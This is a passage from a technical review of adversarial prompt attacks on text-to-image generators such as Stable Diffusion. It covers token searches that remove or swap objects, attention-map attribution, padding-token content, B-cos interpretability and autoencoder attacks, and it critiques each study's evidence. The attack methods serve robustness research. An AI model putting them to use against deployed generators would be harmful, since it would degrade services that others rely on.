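Some dimensions will pass the vote by chance. Ten independent random signs all agree with probability $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. At that rate, one or two of the 768 dimensions in a single token vector would pass, and about 116 of the 59,136 in the full embedding. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many dimensions their mask keeps, so readers can't compare that number with these figures.

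Even a count far above chance would leave some doubt about what the dimensions represent. All ten full sentences are longer than their partners and contain an extra "and", so some dimensions may reflect the length or the "and" instead of the man. Repeating the vote with another phrase, such as "and a bicycle", would show which dimensions the two masks share. The vote also doesn't account for the size of each change, so a dimension that always moves by a tiny amount counts as much as one that moves a lot.

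The formula doesn't penalize changes to the other dimensions, so an attack meant to remove the man could also remove the snake. In the published examples, the brick wall mostly remains when the bicycle disappears, but the scores cover only the removed object. Zhuang and colleagues also don't score the untargeted attack on object removal, and it might remove the man just as well without a mask.

### Swapping one object for another

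Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, tried to replace an object with a particular other one. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and "A horse swimming in a lake". They then looked for five tokens to add to one prompt so that Stable Diffusion 2.1 would draw the object from the other. Writing $H(x)$ for the vectors of all 77 token positions joined into one, the search maximises

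$$S(x') = \cos\big(H(x'),H(x_{\text{target}})\big) - \cos\big(H(x'),H(x_{\text{source}})\big).$$

The search uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. For each added position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score, and keeps the best five. It then makes 512 new prompts by drawing at random from these shortlists, runs the encoder on all of them and keeps the prompt with the highest actual score. The whole process runs 100 times, with a new gradient each time. A bad estimate can put a weak token on a shortlist, but the search still chooses between prompts by their actual scores.

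The method comes from language-model attacks that replace one token at a time. Shahgir and colleagues expected CLIP to respond less to word order than language models do, so they tried replacing all five tokens together at first and fewer later. The success rate rose from 24.4% to 26.4% of 1,000 attacks, a difference small enough to be chance.

An attack counted as successful if at least three of its five pictures matched the target prompt and not the original. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, was used to label the pictures, and its labels matched the majority vote of three people in 86% of a sample of 200. CLIP's labels matched in only 70%, so it is a poor tool for checking whether an object has been swapped.

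Success depended heavily on the direction of the swap:

| Original | Target | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse swimming in a lake | Swan | 90% | 0% |
| Fish in an aquarium | Turtle | 90% | 0% |
| Plane in the sky at sunset | Hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Human dancing in the rain | Robot | 60% | 0% |
| Cabin on a mountain | Backpack | 90% | 20% |
| Man reading in a library | Woman | 70% | 50% |

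Shahgir and colleagues looked for measures that would predict these results. The naturalness of the prompts, as judged by a language model, was almost unrelated to success, with a correlation of 0.05. The base success rate, which is how often the generator draws the target from its ordinary prompt, had a weak correlation of 0.28. Their third measure starts from a prompt with a blank token in place of the noun, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and compares its embedding with those of the two full prompts. They argue that a target closer to this baseline is easier to reach. The mean success rate was 40% for pairs on the favourable side of this measure and 12% for the others. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign if its symbols mean the same as in the attack's score, so this interpretation rests on the explanation in words.)

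Attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the base success rate was at least 90% and the third measure was favourable, compared with 4.7% when neither condition held. These groups contain only 27 and 19 pairs, respectively. On 1,000 pairs made automatically from photo captions, the rates were closer, at 34.9% and 8.7%, partly because some of those pairs don't differ visibly.

The added tokens often name the target. Those that turned a cabin into a backpack included "backpack", and those that turned a guitar into a piano included "piano". When Shahgir and colleagues blocked the word "castle", the search found "palace" or split the word into "cast le". Many of the attack prompts therefore name two objects, and the success rate measures how often the second replaces the first. Du and colleagues had found similar interference between a mountain and a peafowl. When Shahgir and colleagues restricted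 the search to single characters, as in Zhuang and colleagues' attack, the attack could remove an object but couldn't insert a chosen one.

The attack had difficulty changing colours. Changing "a red car on a city road" to a blue car failed every time, and changing a white swan to a black one was also difficult. Other adjectives were easier to swap in at least one direction, such as "sleeping" and "roaring" for a lion.

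Added tokens found with Stable Diffusion 2.1 didn't work on version 1.4, nor did those found with 1.4 work on 2.1, and neither set worked on DALL·E 3. The two versions of Stable Diffusion have different CLIP encoders. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the failure to the encoders' training data because, they write, the encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters. But version 2.1's encoder is larger, so size could matter too. An attacker using this method on a hosted generator therefore needs to know which encoder it has.

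### Which kinds of word an attack can change

Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, applied the same search to six parts of speech. They made 100 pairs of prompts for each part of speech from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The two prompts in each pair differed by one word. The search added ten tokens, and the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives success rates when the search could use the target word and when it couldn't, followed by a human check of the first condition.

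| Part of speech | Target word allowed | Target word blocked | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65% | 51% | 87% |
| Proper noun | 40% | 31% | 53% |
| Adjective | 29% | 24% | 33% |
| Verb | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| Numeral | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Adverb | 3% | 1% | 7% |

A pair counts as a success if at least one of five attacks works. If every attack had an independent 19% chance, five attempts would give 65%, so the rate for nouns isn't comparable with Shahgir and colleagues' 26.4%, which counts single attacks. The automatic rates also rely on CLIP as the judge. Two people checked 15 pairs for each part of speech, and their results follow the same order, which supports the ranking more than the exact percentages.

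The low rate for adverbs may be weak evidence about the attack. A still picture of someone running slowly can look much like one of someone running quickly, and Shahariar and colleagues don't report how often the ordinary target prompt would pass their test. Whether the attack on numerals succeeded depends on the attacker's aim. People judged that 20% of the attacked pairs still matched the original number and 13% matched the target, so at least two thirds matched neither. Those would count as successes for an untargeted attack, except that Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of objects even without an attack.

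Shahariar and colleagues also tried a measure called the semantic shift rate. Let $C(I,P)$ be the CLIP score of a picture and a prompt, with $o$ for the original, $a$ for the attacked version and $t$ for the target:

$$\frac{C(I_a,P_a)-C(I_o,P_o)}{C(I_t,P_t)-C(I_o,P_o)}.$$

Each term compares a picture with its own prompt, so the formula doesn't measure whether the attacked picture has moved towards the target. The denominator can also be close to zero when both ordinary prompts work equally well. The measure had a correlation of −0.13 with the human judgments, compared with 0.99 for the success rate, and the researchers stopped using it.

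They propose that some parts of speech are harder to change because the attack needs more critical tokens, meaning added tokens whose removal makes it fail. To find them, they replaced every combination of the ten added tokens with end tokens and generated a picture for each. They then took the smallest combination whose replacement stopped the attack. With the target word allowed, this combination averaged 7.8 tokens for nouns, 8.2 for verbs and 9.0 for adverbs.

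This explanation has several problems. If at least eight tokens must be removed before an attack fails, the attack survives the loss of any seven, so a higher number should indicate a more robust attack. The paper also reports that removing various subsets of the critical tokens reduced the success rate for nouns to 19.5%, which doesn't fit the procedure it describes. The average for adverbs comes from only three successful attacks, or one when the target word was blocked. The number of critical tokens also can't explain why, with the word blocked, attacks succeeded 51% of the time for nouns but 12% for verbs, since nouns averaged 8.9 critical tokens and verbs 9.0.

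They also suggest that some changes can appear in a picture alongside what was there before. A car and a motorcycle fit in one picture, and an attempt to turn a white swan black may produce a swan with both colours, but one person can't be both standing and lying down. This may help explain why Shahariar and colleagues could change some colours when Shahgir and colleagues couldn't. One of the sets of tokens that Shahariar and colleagues added turned cups of several colours blue. They also had ten tokens instead of five, and five chances to succeed with each pair.

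### Which words an attacker can replace

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, studied which words in a prompt an attacker can use to make a new object appear. They kept the nouns and used a search to replace other words, bringing the prompt's embedding close to CLIP's embeddings of ten pictures of the target object. The search adjusted free vectors but swapped each for the nearest real token before running the encoder, so it scored only prompts that someone could type. It also avoided words closely related to the target's name, and instead found indirect associations such as "deere" for a tractor and "spitfire" for a warplane.

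The tests used 100 prompts and ten target objects on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The middle column below appears to give the share of attacks in which at least one of ten pictures showed the target, since the share is lower with five pictures. The last column gives the share of all pictures that showed the target.

| Words replaced | At least one picture in ten | All pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.1% |
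| Prepositions | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Verbs | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Verbs and prepositions | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| Verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 29.3% | 15.9% |
| All of these | 44.8% | 25.7% |

Zhang, Wang and Liu conclude that verbs are pivotal to a prompt's meaning, but the number of replaceable words may explain much of their result. Their prompts follow the pattern "a dog is chasing a ball in the park", where the verb form takes two words and the preposition one. When they instead added tokens to the end of a prompt, one token gave 4.8%, two gave 14.6% and five gave 35.1%. Two added tokens did about as well as replacing the verbs, and the paper doesn't compare parts of speech with the same number of words replaced.

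The action in a picture can therefore be hard to change even when its verb is a useful word to replace. Shahariar and colleagues tried to turn one action into another, while Zhang, Wang and Liu replaced the verb with a token that adds a new object.

Their paper also provides a better test of the sign vote. They wanted to change a picture's style, for example to watercolour, without losing the object. They compared the original prompt with versions that named other objects, then used a sign vote to select dimensions and penalised changes in them. When the attack added tokens, the object was still recognisable in 87.8% of pictures with the penalty and 71.4% without it. But the attack produced the wanted style at least once in ten pictures for only 28.3% of prompts with the penalty, compared with 66.5% without it. The selected dimensions may well carry the object, but any penalty that weakens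 the attack in general would also preserve more objects. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions would separate the two explanations.

### CAHS-Attack and edits inside words

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combines edits inside the prompt with extra characters at the end. A genetic algorithm first changes three characters in the prompt. Each mutation either tries another character in the same place or restores one character and changes a different one, so the number of edits stays fixed. The prompts whose embeddings are least similar to the original's become starting points for a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks for characters to add at the end.

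The tree search adds three more characters, one per level, and follows the branches with the lowest average similarity so far. It completes unfinished strings with random characters and scores them with the encoder. CAHS-Attack averages these scores, as a standard tree search does, but it also saves the best string so that it doesn't lose a rare good one among many poor ones.

Xia and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the short and long ImageNet prompts that Du and colleagues had used for ATM, with 50,000 pictures per evaluation. The table includes partial versions of the attack. Text similarity is the cosine between the old and new prompt embeddings.

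| Attack | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| ATM | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| Tree search only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
| Edits inside the prompt only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
| Edits plus "###" | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.367 | 0.257 |
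| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

Almost all the improvement comes from editing the prompt. The tree search alone does no better than Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search, and after the edits it lowers the CLIP score by only another 0.014 on short prompts and 0.003 on long ones. On short prompts, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, rose from 65.6 with the edits alone to 118.9 with the full attack. Adding three hash signs raised it to 110.8, so most of that increase didn't need a search.

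The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. Zhuang and colleagues' attack leaves the class name intact, whereas CAHS-Attack can alter it, as when it changed "bicycle" to "bic)cle". A person would still read this as "bicycle", but three changed characters in a short prompt can make a short class name unrecognisable. If the picture then lacks the object, that may be because the prompt no longer names it.

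There is also reason for some caution about the CLIP scores, because Xia and colleagues don't say whether they compared each picture with the original prompt or the edited one. ATM's score on long prompts is higher than the score without an attack, yet Du and colleagues reported that ATM succeeded on 81.2% of these prompts. If the comparison was with the edited prompts, CAHS-Attack's scores could be low partly because any picture would match a garbled prompt badly.

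### Whether the encoder or the denoiser is to blame

Zhuang and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion's weakness to a lack of robustness in its text encoder, as do Xia and colleagues. Their evidence is that an attacker who uses only the encoder can change the picture. But the prompt reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, so any change of wording that alters the picture must also change the embedding, whether the encoder or the denoiser is at fault.

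A failure comes from the encoder if prompts that mean nearly the same get very different embeddings, and from the denoiser if similar embeddings produce very different images or the image leaves out an object that the embedding still contains. Both papers tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept its encoder and denoiser together, so their results can't show which component caused a failure.

Research outside image generation also provides evidence that the encoder is a weak point. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP's encoders do worse than specialised language encoders on tests of language understanding, probably because their training rewards matching text to pictures more than attending to sentence structure. The paper studies how misspellings, paraphrases and other everyday changes affect image search. Image search has no denoiser, so any instability caused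 by a change of wording must come from the embeddings.

*Robustness in Both Domains* comes closer to a direct test by replacing the encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with versions built to withstand attacks. The attack changes characters in a caption to make its embedding less similar to the original, and a different CLIP model scores the pictures. With up to two edits per caption, the original SDXL drew completely different pictures for two of five sample captions. This is consistent with a fragile encoder, though five captions are very few. A sturdier encoder also passes a smaller change on to the denoiser, so it could protect the picture even if the denoiser amplifies small changes, and its success as a defence wouldn't prove that the original encoder was the cause.

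Other results suggest that the denoiser contributes. Shahariar and colleagues encoded the original prompt and the added tokens separately, joined the two embeddings and gave them to the denoiser. It still generated the target, as it did for all their successful attacks. The added tokens couldn't have altered the vectors of the original words, so the original object was still in the embedding and the denoiser favoured the target. Du and colleagues got the same outcome when they joined the embeddings of a mountain and a peafowl.

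Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP's text encoder to classify their altered prompts. When it assigned a prompt to the target class, at least one of ten pictures showed the target in 66.9% of cases, compared with 21.8% for all altered prompts. Moving the embedding to the target class helps, but in the remaining third of these cases none of the ten pictures showed the target.

They also looked at the attention map from the denoiser's first step for successful attacks that added one token. In 83.6% of these maps, a person could already recognise the target. This suggests that the outcome is often settled early in denoising, but they don't report the same check for failed attacks, whose maps might look similar.

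In Xia and colleagues' table, moving the text embedding further did not always lower the CLIP score more. On long prompts, Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search reduced the text similarity from 1 to 0.797 without changing the CLIP score. On short prompts, ATM moved the embedding further than the genetic search but lowered the CLIP score less. The effect on the picture depends on the direction in which the embedding moves as well as the distance, and the denoiser determines which directions matter.

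The best explanation of the evidence is that the text encoder and the denoiser both contribute to an attack's effect. Changing a few characters can move the encoder's embedding a long way, and the denoiser determines whether that move removes an object, adds one or has little effect. A tester can use the encoder to find candidate prompts with little compute, but has to generate images before ranking the prompts.

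### Generators with other text encoders

All the prompt attacks in this part of the literature targeted versions of Stable Diffusion with CLIP encoders, except when Shahgir and colleagues tried to transfer their attack to DALL·E 3 and failed. Liu and colleagues showed that prompt attacks can work without CLIP on DeepFloyd, and Li and colleagues showed the same for video generators, but both groups evaluated finished pictures or videos during their searches.

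Ordinary variations in wording have much less effect. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, the average CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro was 32.05 before perturbation and 32.00 afterwards. Kolors, whose text encoder is a language model, had the highest robustness score of the generators tested. The paper describes a high robustness score as a sign of stability in one place and of sensitivity in another, so the CLIP scores before and after perturbation are easier to interpret. Because these are averages, a few prompts could fail badly without changing them much.

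An attack of this kind on FLUX would have to account for both of its text encoders. CLIP gives the denoiser a single summary vector, while T5 provides the separate token vectors, so disrupting CLIP alone may not be enough. The attacker could minimise the sum of the two encoders' similarities, but would need images to decide how much weight to give each.

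## Attention maps and other ways of tracing an image to words

An attacker who has a generator's weights can record its cross-attention maps while it makes a picture, and many researchers treat these maps as evidence of which words shaped which parts of the picture. A single generation produces maps for every word in the prompt, whereas leave-one-out removal needs at least one extra generation per word.

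### How DAAM builds a map for each word

Diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM, combine the attention weights from one generation into a heat map for each word. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used attention because the usual methods didn't suit diffusion models. Gradient methods would have needed a backward pass for every pixel at every step. Methods that perturb the input were unsuitable because even minor changes produced very different pictures in pilot experiments.

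Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation with their own learned weights. Every head produces a map for each token at each denoising step, and the deepest layers produce the coarsest maps. DAAM enlarges all the maps to the size of the picture and adds them up. For word $k$ at pixel $(x,y)$,

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{i,j,\ell}\Big(\tilde F^{(i)\downarrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]+\tilde F^{(i)\uparrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]\Big),$$

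where $\tilde F$ is an enlarged map, $i$ runs over layers, $j$ over denoising steps and $\ell$ over heads. The arrows mark the two halves of the U-Net, which first shrinks the latent and then enlarges it again.

Take the prompt "monkey with hat walking" and a toy picture with only four regions, two heads and two steps. The maps for "hat" might look like this:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
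|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, head 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 1, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step 2, head 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps every pixel whose sum reaches a chosen fraction of the word's highest sum. At a fraction of 0.4, the cutoff is 0.48, so the outline of "hat" covers the top two regions. At 0.5, the cutoff is 0.60, and the outline covers only the top left region.

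Tang and colleagues tested these outlines on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 pictures from photo captions and another 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, then traced the objects by hand. They compared the outlines using intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. With a fraction of 0.4, DAAM averaged 60.7% on the ordinary captions and 58.3% on the swapped ones. Two outlines of equal size score 60% when they share three quarters of their area. Marking the whole picture scored 21.1% and 19.3%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained on hand-drawn outlines, scored 71.6% and 70.9%. DAAM locates objects fairly well for a method without such training.

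A word like "quickly" has no outline to trace, so for other parts of speech Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps from "bad" to "excellent". Maps for nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and verbs averaged about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". These ratings show that the maps look plausible, but they are weaker evidence of how words influence the image, since some saliency maps for classifiers looked convincing even when the network's weights were random.

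DAAM weights every attention head equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only some heads, selected by scores for how strongly each one responds to a given visual concept.

### Where a word acts and how much it matters

A heat map shows where in the picture a word received attention. To choose a word to edit, an attacker needs to know how much the picture would change without it. A word's attention and its effect on the picture can differ widely, even within a single attention head.

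At one position, a head outputs the average $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ its value. If the attacker removes token $k$ and the other tokens' vectors stay the same, the softmax divides its weight among them in proportion to what they already had. The new output $o'$ then differs from the old one by

$$o'-o=\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(o-v_k).$$

How much the output changes when a word is removed depends on the word's weight and on how far its value lies from the average. Suppose a position in a picture of a bedroom gives "bed" a weight of 0.5, "mattress" 0.4 and "lamp" 0.1. For simplicity, let "bed" and "mattress" each have a value of 1 and "lamp" a value of 0, so the output is 0.9. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the output falls to 0.8 without "bed" and rises to 1.0 without "lamp". Both removals change the output by 0.1, although "bed" has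 five times the weight of "lamp".

The outlines are even less suitable for ranking words, because DAAM sets each word's cutoff relative to that word's own maximum. So even a comma gets an outline, though Tang and colleagues note that its weights are small. The raw sums avoid this problem but still leave out the values.

An experiment with adjectives shows that the values matter in practice. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" while making the generator reuse the attention maps from the first prompt. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Since the maps were identical, they can't explain the difference between the pictures. In a similar test with a blue, green or red car, the car's colour also tinted the street behind it. These are individual examples, and Tang and colleagues don't measure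 how much of the background changes on average.

When the attention maps for two words overlap heavily, the generator tends to leave out one or both objects. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts naming two objects, either similar ones such as a giraffe and a zebra, or dissimilar ones such as a cake and a bus. Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures for similar pairs and 61% for dissimilar pairs. When the two words' outlines had an intersection over union of at most 0.4, both objects appeared in 71.7% to 77.5% of the pictures, depending on the kind of pair. At 0.6 or more, the range was 9.8% to 36%. A tester could use high overlap as a warning sign, but the overlap may be a result of the failure, because if the generator draws only one animal, both words' maps are likely to fall on it.

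### Content in padding and end tokens

Treating an attention map as the influence of one word assumes that the word's content stays in its own token. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) tested the padding tokens, which fill the unused part of the prompt window and should contain the least content.

Like Kaplan and colleagues, they swapped vectors after encoding. They kept either the words or the padding from the real prompt and took everything else from an empty prompt, which consists entirely of padding. They used 500 prompts with ten seeds each, so every mixture produced 5,000 pictures per generator. The table gives the kernel inception distance between each mixture's pictures and those made with the full embedding. This distance is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, and a low value means the two sets are similar.

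| Generator | Text encoder when training the generator | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Fixed | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fixed | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Fixed | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In generators with a fixed text encoder, the encoder put almost nothing useful into the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, which uses an adapted language model as its encoder, pictures made from the padding alone were closer to the normal pictures than those made from the words. Most of the padding's content was near the words. Pictures from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

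Padding that is empty when it leaves the encoder can still pick up information from the words and the unfinished picture, because FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 update their text tokens during denoising. Toker and colleagues made the same swaps in FLUX before every attention block at every step. They compared the results with pictures from the full prompt by measuring the cosine similarity of their CLIP image vectors, which was 0.91 with words only, 0.72 with padding only and 0.46 with the empty prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy style but not the requested scene. In some examples, running FLUX without padding also changed the picture. "A boy visiting a zoo" then came with vague or hybrid animals.

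CLIP's end token is a separate case because CLIP is trained to summarize the whole prompt in it. When Toker and colleagues kept this token and replaced all the others, the CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 on SDXL. Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar test on SDXL-Turbo, where 62% of the pictures generated from the end token alone matched the prompt, compared with 73% of those generated from the full prompt.

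In 2026, *STEDiff* showed much the same for just one of the end tokens that pad the prompt, though with example pictures instead of a success rate. The paper also found that the similarity between the first end token and the later ones falls faster for prompts with two people and two activities than for prompts with one of each, which suggests that the later end tokens lose part of a complicated prompt.

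### Meaning that leaks from one word to another

When Kaplan and colleagues generated pictures from single tokens in FLUX-schnell, 89% of names and other items had at least one token that produced the right object. In SDXL-Turbo, 55% had no such token, which fits the finding that CLIP puts much of the meaning in the end token.

A token's vector can also carry the wrong meaning, as when mentioning a table near the word "pool" made the vector for "pool" mean a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which the context makes an ambiguous word clear to a reader but the generator gets it wrong. For instance, "A standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" produced a zebra crossing. When they generated a picture from the ambiguous word's vector alone, the picture already showed the wrong meaning in 93% of cases.

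They then encoded a short phrase, such as "standing zebra", and replaced the misleading vectors in the full prompt with the phrase's vectors. The share of prompts with the wrong meaning fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. The starting rates are high because the researchers selected prompts that had failed. The drop is still strong evidence that the vectors for the ambiguous phrase caused most of the errors, since the rest of the embedding stayed the same.

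Nano-Banana, a generator whose internal vectors outsiders can't inspect, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kaplan and colleagues changed the misleading context in its prompts, for example replacing a baseball stadium with a football stadium in a prompt about bats. The change restored the intended meaning in 26% of the prompts, and in 42% of those where the ambiguous word came after the misleading context.

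These results are a problem for an attack that edits only the word with the highest attention. In the bus station example, that word might be "zebra", but the damage comes from "bus station". Someone who wanted to remove the animal from the image could add a bus station to the prompt without changing "zebra". An attacker would never find this edit by ranking the words already in the prompt.

The ranking can also be a poor guide to an edit's full effect. In a CLIP-based generator, a word affects the vectors of later tokens, but its own attention map doesn't show this, so an early word with little attention may be a better target than a late word with more. Some of the attention also goes to tokens that the attacker can't edit as words. Toker and colleagues found that the end token in SDXL and many padding tokens in FLUX received substantial attention in the main areas of the pictures.

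If an attacker alters a word's vector after encoding, the end tokens still hold a copy of the original meaning, so the object may appear in the image anyway. Editing the text before encoding avoids this problem.

### Building a generator with readable token scores

Attention weights describe only one part of the computation. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt the denoiser so that its output splits into one contribution per token.

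An ordinary neuron multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant, the bias. A B-cos neuron has no bias and computes

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. With $B=2$ and $x=(3,4)$, a neuron with $\hat w=(1,0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and outputs $0.6\times 3=1.8$. A neuron with $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$ points in the same direction as the input, so its cosine is 1 and it outputs 5. A large output therefore requires weights that resemble the input, which makes them easier for people to interpret.

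For a given input, a stack of such neurons amounts to a single matrix $W(x)$, and the output is $W(x)x$. If $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, its relevance score is

$$S_i=\frac{\big|\sum_{h,w,c}W(x)_i\,x_i\big|}{\sum_j\big|\sum_{h,w,c}W(x)_j\,x_j\big|},$$

where the inner sums run over the height, width and colour channels of the picture. The scores add up to 1, and one backward pass computes all of them.

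The token scores would be exact if the tokens were the only input, but the denoiser also receives the noisy picture and the noise level, which act as biases. To see how much this matters, Bernold and colleagues rebuilt a picture of "a penguin with green hat" from the token contributions alone. After they corrected its brightness, the mean squared error was 0.0045 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores captured most of the computation in this case.

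The generator is based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but is far simpler. It makes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and was trained on 100,000 images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. It skips CLIP's text encoder and uses the raw vector of each token, so the encoder can't move meaning from one word to another. The table shows average relevance scores for words that each appeared in more than 1,000 captions.

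| Kind of word | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Objects | muffins 30.1%, flamingo 27.8%, banana 20.6%, penguin 17.1%, cat 15.6% |
| Colours | pink 19.1%, black 15.7%, green 12.4%, white 4.9% |
| Function words | by 8.9%, and 6.2%, with 5.8%, a 3.0%, or 1.9% |
| Words about licences | free 1.6%, stock 1.3% |

Nouns usually score above function words, with exceptions such as "by", which scores higher than "baby" at 5.9%. A word's frequency correlates only weakly with its relevance (−0.145).

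In one example, Bernold and colleagues used the same seed with four slightly different prompts. Replacing "flamingo", which had a high relevance score, with "pizza" changed the picture completely. Replacing "small" with "big" changed some colours but left the structure alone. "Fluffy" had a very low score in many of the pictures. They caution that high relevance doesn't mean that the model understands a concept. One picture had a purple, cloud-like shape in a corner, and they suggest that the model may simply associate purple with "flamingo". They add that small changes in the prompt can send the denoising in a different direction, so how relevance relates to changes in the picture isn't immediately clear.

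Another reason to doubt the score is that it adds the colour values together. The generator stores each pixel as red, green and blue plus the complement of each, so the six values should always add up to 3. If a token raises red by 0.2 and lowers red's complement by 0.2, the two contributions cancel and the token's score stays the same. A word can therefore recolour part of the picture without raising its relevance score.

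A second version kept the full CLIP encoder and predicted the noise instead of the clean picture. In the sample that Bernold and colleagues analysed, the end token contributed much more than the prompt's words, and the 70 padding tokens together made up about 45% of the total. These figures are less reliable, because the picture rebuilt from the token contributions looked like noise. But they agree with the other evidence that tokens other than the words' own carry much of what CLIP sends to the denoiser.

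### Practical uses, and the missing link to attacks

Attention scores have helped improve pictures. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* starts ten seeds for each prompt, measures attention to the main nouns after 10 of 50 denoising steps, and finishes only the three seeds with the highest values. This takes about 73 runs of the denoiser per finished picture instead of 50.

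On one set of prompts, the method raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, from 0.061 to 0.197. On another set, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 1.037 to 1.134, but Hunyuan-DiT's rose only from 0.813 to 0.814. Attention to the main nouns worked better for choosing seeds than attention to adjectives, verbs or prepositions. A tester could reverse the selection to look for seeds on which a prompt is likely to fail. However, the method compares attention to the same word across seeds, so it gives little evidence of whether one word matters more than another.

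Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, used attention to train a generator on pairs of pictures in which people preferred one to the other. Their method adds the same noise to both pictures and measures how much the denoiser's error differs at each position $s$. If $d(s)$ is that difference and $A_k(s)$ the attention to word $k$ in the preferred picture, the word's initial weight is

$$w_k\propto\sum_s A_k(s)\,d(s).$$

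A word gets a high weight if the two pictures differ in the region that attends to it. If the prompt describes a robot with the number 42 on its chest, "42" should gain weight when only one picture shows it clearly. In a controlled test, the colour, shape and texture words that mattered received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words that didn't. Raters preferred pictures from the resulting version of SDXL to those from a standard training method in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

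Controls with flattened or shuffled weights indicate that the placement of the weights matters. But the weights depend on the error differences as well as attention, so these controls don't isolate attention's contribution.

None of these experiments ranks words by attention or relevance and then attacks them, so it is still an assumption that high-scoring words are the easiest to attack. The nearest evidence comes from comparing parts of speech. Numerals and adverbs had the lowest-rated maps in Tang and colleagues' study, and Shahariar and colleagues had the least success attacking the same two types. But the ratings measured how sensible a map looked, not how high a word scored, and both results may only reflect the difficulty of showing a number or an adverb in a still picture.

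## Choosing what to attack when the input is an image

Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker who perturbs an input image can follow the gradient directly. Most such attacks change nearly every pixel a little, without ranking them. The attacker mainly has to choose whether to disrupt the generator's image encoder, its denoiser or the whole process up to the finished output.

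### Three objectives for attacking an autoencoder

Early work on this choice used autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that rebuilds the picture from the code. Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder to encode and decode images. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagined a sender who transmits latent codes instead of pictures to save bandwidth. An attacker gives the sender a picture that looks harmless, but the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a different image, such as a request for money.

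The attacker starts from a source picture $x$, chooses a target picture $x_t$ and looks for a perturbed picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert_2+\ell(x^*),$$

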